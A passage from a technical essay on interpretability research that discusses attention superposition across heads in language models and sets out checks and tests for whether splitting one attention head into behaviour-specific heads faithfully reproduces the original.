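In Jermyn and colleagues' multi-token transcoders, each unit can combine the attention patterns of several heads, as in the January 2024 model. To test whether this matters, they trained a version in which each unit could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. Its units were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

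Redundancy could explain part of the difference. If two heads continue repeated text and write in the same direction, an ordinary transcoder can represent them with one unit, while the restricted version needs two, even though neither head would be hard to understand alone.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together used roughly half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer, at the same error. They chose those layers because these had the clearest induction heads, so other pairs may have less in common. If a behaviour spans layers, splitting all the heads of one layer together recovers only part of it.

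He and colleagues estimated how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa unit. For every unit in Pythia-160M, they found the smallest number of heads that together account for over 90% of its output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

They also say that about 25% of units are spread across multiple heads, which fits this breakdown only if "multiple" means three or more. Including units that need two heads, the share is about half. The share also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as needing at least two.

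One of these units performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, but in a general test of induction, head 5.0 contributed more than six times as much as head 5.7. Someone who relied on the general test might split only head 5.0 and miss about half of the layer's induction for "you".

Bushnaq and colleagues found that their query and key pieces spread over several heads, but they consider this only weak evidence that the heads share a computation. The previous-token pair is stronger evidence, because removing it affected several heads at once.

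They then compared the directions each head reads from and writes to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary, to test whether these heads move the same information. The overlaps were mostly close to those of random matrices, and lower for some pairs. This suggests that the heads attend to the same tokens but carry largely different information, perhaps because one head cannot read enough by itself. If so, splitting one head would give a piece that makes sense alone but carries only part of what the model moves from the previous token.

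### Why there is still no confirmed example

These findings seem to conflict with Luger and colleagues' view that no one has confirmed attention superposition in a real language model. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish distributed computation, in which several heads contribute to one behaviour, from superposition, in which a layer spreads its computations over fewer heads than there are computations. A layer with six heads could spread four behaviours over all six without superposition in this sense.

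Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear from several heads together. The heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that jointly predict line breaks don't qualify, because each makes sense alone. The researchers also want to find a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

| Claim | Evidence in real language models |
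|---|---|
| Several heads contribute to one behaviour | Direct evidence from VPD, and further support from Lorsa and transcoders |
| A layer spreads more behaviours over its heads than it has heads | Indirect evidence from the single-head transcoder test |
| A behaviour makes sense only when one looks at several heads together | No confirmed example |

For someone splitting a head, the first claim is enough to make a piece incomplete. The third would make it misleading.

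### When a head is not a natural unit

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines this problem in transformers for which the correct computation is known. Several independent hidden factors generate the training sequences, and the model has to update its prediction for each factor separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found that transformers trained on such data represent each factor in its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. This suggests that each factor might also have its own heads.

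The ICML paper shows that it need not. Let $P_k$ be the projection onto factor $k$'s part of the residual stream. What the layer moves from position $j$ to position $i$ for that factor is

$$P_k \sum_h A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j$$

A correct prediction constrains only this sum, so the individual heads can vary a lot. For example, if two heads have the same attention pattern, one can add any matrix $M$ to one head's $W_{OV}$ and subtract it from the other's without changing the layer's output, as long as both heads have enough rank. A faithful split of either head would then reproduce $M$, even though $M$ cancels out in the layer's output.

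In the paper, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle a single factor, and others contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the data, the number of heads and the course of training. An individual head could look uninterpretable even when the heads together did exactly what the theory predicted.

To recover the shared computation, the paper introduces "effective subspace attention", which combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write to a given subspace. This works because the relevant subspaces are known, which is not the case in a language model, where it is hard to tell whether a confusing head has several jobs, belongs to a larger group or is the wrong unit to study. The result shows that sharing can arise in training, but not how often it does in language models.

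### Checks before splitting a head alone

A few measurements can show whether a particular head is a reasonable candidate for splitting by itself.

1. **Find other heads that attend the same way.** Luger and colleagues can choose a pair of tokens in HeadVis and rank every head by how strongly it attends between them. The public release lacks this function, but one can compute the same ranking from a model's attention patterns. It should cover many examples of each behaviour, since two heads may coincide on one pair by chance.

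2. **Measure each head's share of the output.** If a behaviour writes along a direction $u$, one can compare $u \cdot o_i^h$ across all the heads of the layer. Kamath and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, do something similar when they calculate how much each head contributes to the link between two features. The 90% threshold of He and colleagues is a sensible starting point for deciding that a head works alone.

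3. **Look for cancellation where the behaviour is absent.** The negative copying head has its largest effect when 0 is missing, and at those positions the two heads' outputs cancel. Examples of successful predictions would never reveal this. One should therefore also check ordinary text for pairs of heads whose outputs point in opposite directions.

4. **Compare the heads' weights.** *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) uses the projection kernel, which measures the overlap between two heads' subspaces from the angles between them. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the kernel is the sum of the squared entries of $U^{\top}V$. For two heads of GPT-2 Small it ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces give about 5.3. A high value is a reason to look closer. A low value for the OV circuits doesn't rule out sharing,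 as the previous-token heads show.

5. **Ablate heads together as well as separately.** If removing two heads does far more damage than the sum of removing each one, they probably back each other up. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that models can have several largely separate sets of connections that each perform the same task well. It also found a set of just three connections, none of which was individually indispensable. A small effect from ablating one head therefore doesn't show that the head plays no part in the behaviour.

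If these checks show that a small group of heads in the same layer shares the behaviour, one can split the whole group instead of the single head. The new heads then have to reproduce only the sum of the group's outputs, $\sum_{h \in S} o_i^h$, which excludes anything that cancels within the group. But a group has more behaviours to identify and more weights to fit, and splitting it doesn't help if the other contributors are in a different layer.

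### The case for ignoring superposition at first

Luger and colleagues suggest ignoring superposition at first, which is practical for a few reasons. A method has to handle leaks and competition between behaviours whether or not other heads are involved, and failures would be harder to diagnose in a group of heads. About half of Lorsa's units also come mainly from one head, which suggests that many behaviours are concentrated enough in single heads for a first attempt.

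Splitting one head could also help to find superposition. If a split isolates two clear behaviours and leaves a third piece that affects predictions but makes no sense alone, that piece would be a good place to look for the confirmed example that Luger and colleagues want. A poor fit or an incomplete list of behaviours could also leave such a piece, so one would first have to rule those out.

Researchers may mistake the pieces for complete explanations. A plausible label for a piece can be wrong, as with the negative copying head, and matching the original head's output more closely will not correct it. An automatic method that ignored superposition would repeat the mistake across thousands of heads, too many for anyone to check each piece by hand.

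This caution applies even to the line-width head. It is one of several heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 compute line width, so a new head for line breaks would isolate only one of those heads' contributions. Other heads may also share its remaining two behaviours. For now, it seems reasonable to ignore superposition for early-layer heads that pass the checks, as long as researchers describe each new head as isolating what the *original head* contributes to a behaviour.

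## Testing whether the split is right

Luger and colleagues want new heads that each isolate one behaviour and together replicate the original head. A split could seem to do both on ordinary text and still work differently from the original. There is no agreed set of tests for split heads, but researchers who replace other parts of a model have developed tests that also apply to split heads. Comparing outputs takes the least compute, so it makes sense to start with that.

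### Matching the output

One runs the original model on a large amount of text and gives the new heads the same residual streams. If $\hat{o}_i$ is their summed output at position $i$ and $o_i$ is the original head's, the normalised error, or fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{o}_i - o_i \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i - \bar{o} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the original head's average output. An FVU of 0 is a perfect match, and always writing the average would give 1. The text has to be varied, because two very different functions can agree on one input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes this point about circuits, the subsets of a model's components that researchers identify as performing a task.

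Averaging over all text can hide the loss of a rare behaviour. If years account for 2% of the variance in a head's output, a split that ignores years completely can still have an FVU of 0.02. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report a severe case. They trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data generated from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. One should therefore calculate the error separately for each behaviour, and again for positions where no behaviour occurs, since leaks appear there.

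Any leftover head should be switched off for this test, because it can hide a bad split by making up for whatever the other heads miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in replacement models that match the original exactly on a given prompt only because error terms add back what the interpretable parts miss.

The next step is to put the new heads into the model and measure how much its predictions change. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the original and modified models' next-token probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical. Many heads have little effect on most predictions, so this number needs to be compared with the divergence from removing the head altogether. If removing the head gives a divergence of 0.002, a split that gives 0.001 has lost half of the head's effect. Small changes in prediction loss can also matter more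 than they seem to. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out the remainder of their decomposition, the loss rose only slightly, to a level the original model had reached after about 82% of its training compute.

### Why output and predictions can disagree

Shabalin and Piotrowski call the match to a layer's output "reconstruction" and the match to the model's predictions "replacement". The two can disagree because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error $e$ at one position, the divergence is roughly

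$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^{\top} H e$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. There is no linear term because the divergence is already at its minimum when $e = 0$. FVU, by contrast, counts every direction equally. Suppose the sensitivity is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An error of length 0.3 along the first gives a divergence of 0.45, while an error of length 1 along the second gives only 0.05. The first error does nine times as much damage with less than a tenth of the squared length.

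Shabalin and Piotrowski found a disagreement of this kind when they compared transcoders with pruned MLP layers, in which they kept only the most active neurons at each position. In Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone gave an FVU above 1 and a high divergence. When they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained much higher. Further corrections improved the FVU but not the divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The pruned layers' lower divergence may be partly due to training, since the correction was trained partly to reduce divergence.

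If splitting a head preserves the model's predictions but the new heads' combined output doesn't match the original head's, there are two likely explanations. The errors may lie in directions that later layers ignore, or fine-tuning may have taught the new heads to do something useful that the original head never did. The second would be a serious flaw in an explanation of the original head, so it is safer to train the new heads to match its output and use the predictions as a check. If the output matches well but the predictions don't, the split has probably lost something small that the model relies on.

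### Removing one head at a time

To test isolation, one removes each new head in turn and measures how much of each behaviour remains. "Removing" here means replacing the head's output with its average. For the positions where behaviour $b$ occurs, the share of the original output that remains is

$$\text{share}_b = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} \hat{o}_i \cdot o_i}{\sum_{i \in b} \lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is now the sum of the remaining heads, and every output has its average subtracted first. The table shows what the result might look like for the line-width head. **The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.**

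| New head removed | Years remaining | Long words remaining | Line breaks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Years head | 3% | 92% | 97% |
| Words head | 96% | 3% | 73% |
| Line-break head | 99% | 93% | 24% |

In this example, the years head is well isolated, because removing it eliminates the output for years and barely affects the other behaviours. Removing the words head also removes about a quarter of the output for line breaks, so that head is not well isolated. The first row does not show this problem. The formula also ignores any part of a head's output at right angles to the original output, so one should check the size of each head's output as well.

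The next step is to repeat the removals in the full model and look at its predictions. These results are harder to interpret because later layers can compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that such self-repair can make a component seem less important than it is and lead researchers to misjudge what it did. For example, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As it removed them, the net contribution of backup heads grew, and other heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

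One way around this is to compare each removal with an equivalent intervention on the original head, so that later layers can compensate in both cases. For head 1.4 of attn-only-4l, removing a new indentation head should hurt performance on the indentation prompts about as much as blocking the indentation attention in the original head did, and should barely affect performance on the induction prompts.

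The values that replace a removed component can change the conclusion. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether, in pairs of equally large circuits, the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduces more of the model's behaviour on new examples. On the Greater-Than task, the higher-scoring circuit was the worse one in 4.4% of cases when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros, which is slightly worse than guessing. A result about isolation should therefore hold for at least two kinds of replacement.

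### Baselines

These numbers mean little without comparisons to splits that should fail. Three are worth running:

- **Scaled copies of the original head.** Removing one of three copies leaves 67% of every behaviour, so the isolation test exposes them immediately.

- **A random split.** This keeps the original attention pattern and divides the value vector among the heads with random projections. In a head of dimension 64, suppose a behaviour uses a single value direction. Each of three equal projections would capture about a third of it, typically varying by about 8 percentage points between random splits, if $W_O$ roughly preserves lengths. Repeating the split many times shows how much isolation can arise by chance.

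- **The same number of heads trained without a penalty or labels.** If these isolate the behaviours equally well, the penalty or labels did not cause the separation.

*MechRL* (2026) uses a similar check for circuits, replacing the chosen connections with a random set of the same size. If the random set works too, the particular connections don't matter.

Korznikov and colleagues show why we can't judge a split to be right just because its heads are easy to describe. They trained autoencoders on real models but fixed some of the parts at random values or kept them close to a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model. One restricted version could still learn a fair amount, because its directions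 only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Even so, we can't conclude from scores this close that normal training found the model's real features.

### Inputs outside the training text

A split may match the original head on familiar text and fail elsewhere. For the years head, one can put every year from 1000 to 1999 into a fixed prompt and plot the new head's attention next to the original's. The new head should keep the cutoff at 1986.

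The same sweep tests the head on years that are rare in ordinary text, such as 1137. The test is more informative if the training examples leave out a block of years, perhaps the whole fifteenth century. A head that has learned the general rule should still link "1" to the left-out endings. If it fails on them, it has probably memorised particular endings.

The test set should also include:

- near misses that played no part in building the heads;

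- texts where two behaviours compete at the same position;

- text of a different kind or length from the training text, such as code or very long documents.

Researchers can often construct many of these inputs, which makes it easy to see rare failures that barely affect the average error. Passing the tests makes it less likely that the heads rely on a shortcut, but two different mechanisms can still agree on new inputs.

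### The right answer by a different route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this problem to sorting, where different algorithms can produce the same sorted list. Its toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original layer does not use.

The original layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

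$$|x_k| = \text{ReLU}(x_k) + \text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. The new feature lets the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$. The transcoder's output is still correct, but the original layer has no special mechanism for $p$.

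A small change to the input shows the difference. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the first number falls from 1 to 0.9. The original layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers, but the extra feature outputs 0.9 for all three because it treats them as a unit.

The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes with a small change in each input. When Olah penalised differences between the two Jacobians, the extra feature disappeared, but some other features stayed slightly distorted. He doesn't think a perfect match is the right goal for real models, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out. He calls the note very preliminary.

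Transcoders for real models do poorly on this test. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's. The features that nearly duplicate single neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

The same comparison works for a split head. Without rotary encoding, a small change at an earlier position $j$ affects the head's output at $i$ through

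$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\left[W_{OV} + \frac{(W_{OV}\,x_j - o_i)\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right]$$

The first term describes the change in what the head copies, and the second the change in how strongly it attends. The new heads' Jacobians should add up to the original head's. One can estimate the difference with little compute by adding small random vectors to the residual stream and comparing the outputs. Removing specific features is also a useful test. If deleting the feature for "current token is 1" stops the original head from attending to "1", it should stop the years head too. If the years head keeps attending to "1", its attention depends on some other cue.

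New heads can't depart from the original mechanism as much as some other replacements can, because they read the same inputs as the original head and write to the same layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies replacements that span several layers. In a toy model with known mechanisms, these replacements could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

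### When the irrelevant parts are not irrelevant

Leaving out parts that matter is another way to get the right answer for the wrong reason. Bushnaq and colleagues found a case of this with VPD when they looked for the pieces that the model needs to predict "her" after "lost" in the prompt "The princess lost her crown".

| Pieces kept | Other pieces switched off | Other pieces set adversarially |
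|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces alone raise this to 0.895, and they also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But a probability so far above the full model's is a sign that the six pieces leave out part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues set each of the other pieces to whatever strength did the most damage, the probability of "her" fell almost to zero. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words.

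The second example shows that an ordinary ablation can miss an essential part. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output pieces of one attention layer reduces this to 0.015. But switching off everything outside the 158 pieces selected for this prompt, and then removing the same attention pieces, leaves the probability at about 1. The adversarial setting revealed that these pieces matter, with a probability of 0.021.

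This test is much easier for a split head because there are so few parts. At a year ending, the words head and the line-break head should be irrelevant, so one can multiply their outputs by any $m_W$ and $m_L$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{o}_i = o_i^{(Y)} + m_W\, o_i^{(W)} + m_L\, o_i^{(L)}$$

The squared error is a convex function of the two multipliers, so at any position it is largest when each multiplier is 0 or 1. Four combinations are therefore enough to check for each behaviour. Checking them would reveal two heads that write large, opposite vectors at year endings, which cancel when both heads are present. For predictions, the worst case may lie between 0 and 1, so a short search is still necessary.

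Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require of a whole model, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. With three heads, requiring robustness for every combination is reasonable.

### Choosing the number of heads

The error cannot determine how many heads to use, because the original head alone already gives zero error. The number has to be chosen by checking isolation. There are too few heads if a new head still has two behaviours that meet the criteria for counting them separately, and too many if two heads split a single behaviour between them.

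The usual sign of over-splitting is an arbitrary boundary. Suppose one new head handles the 1700s and another the 1800s, although both attend to "1" and write in the same direction. Together they use no more output directions than either one alone, so they are probably parts of one behaviour. A head for years and a head for line breaks would together use nearly as many directions as the sum of their separate counts. This comparison is only a guide, because two separate behaviours can share directions, as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" do.

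In the extreme case, a method could invent a separate piece for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would reproduce every output perfectly without using information about the model's internals. VPD's masks rule this out. For the same reason, testing every combination of heads discourages splitting a head into narrow fragments.

Another useful check is to repeat the training with different random starting weights for the new heads, since real behaviours should reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. About 30% of features had a close match in the other transcoder when each had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when each had a million, so most of the additional features were not stable. For a split, one could train several times at each number of available heads and see whether the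 same few heads remain in use. The number of heads in use may never settle, since Jermyn and colleagues found no natural cluster sizes when they grouped attention features.

### No agreed pass mark

There appears to be no accepted threshold for how closely a split must match the original head or how well it must isolate each behaviour. Standards for circuits also vary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Marks and colleagues, in a study of sparse features, interpreted circuits with a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the behaviour.

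The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The standard model needs fewer connections to reproduce 70% of the behaviour, and the two are tied at 80% to 85%. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained one needs 2,000.

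Researchers who split a head should report the error for each behaviour for splits into several different numbers of heads, the full isolation table, and the same results for the baselines. Readers can then judge the separation without an agreed threshold. For example, they might see that removing the years head leaves 3% of the output for years, while the best of ten splits trained without a penalty leaves 40%.
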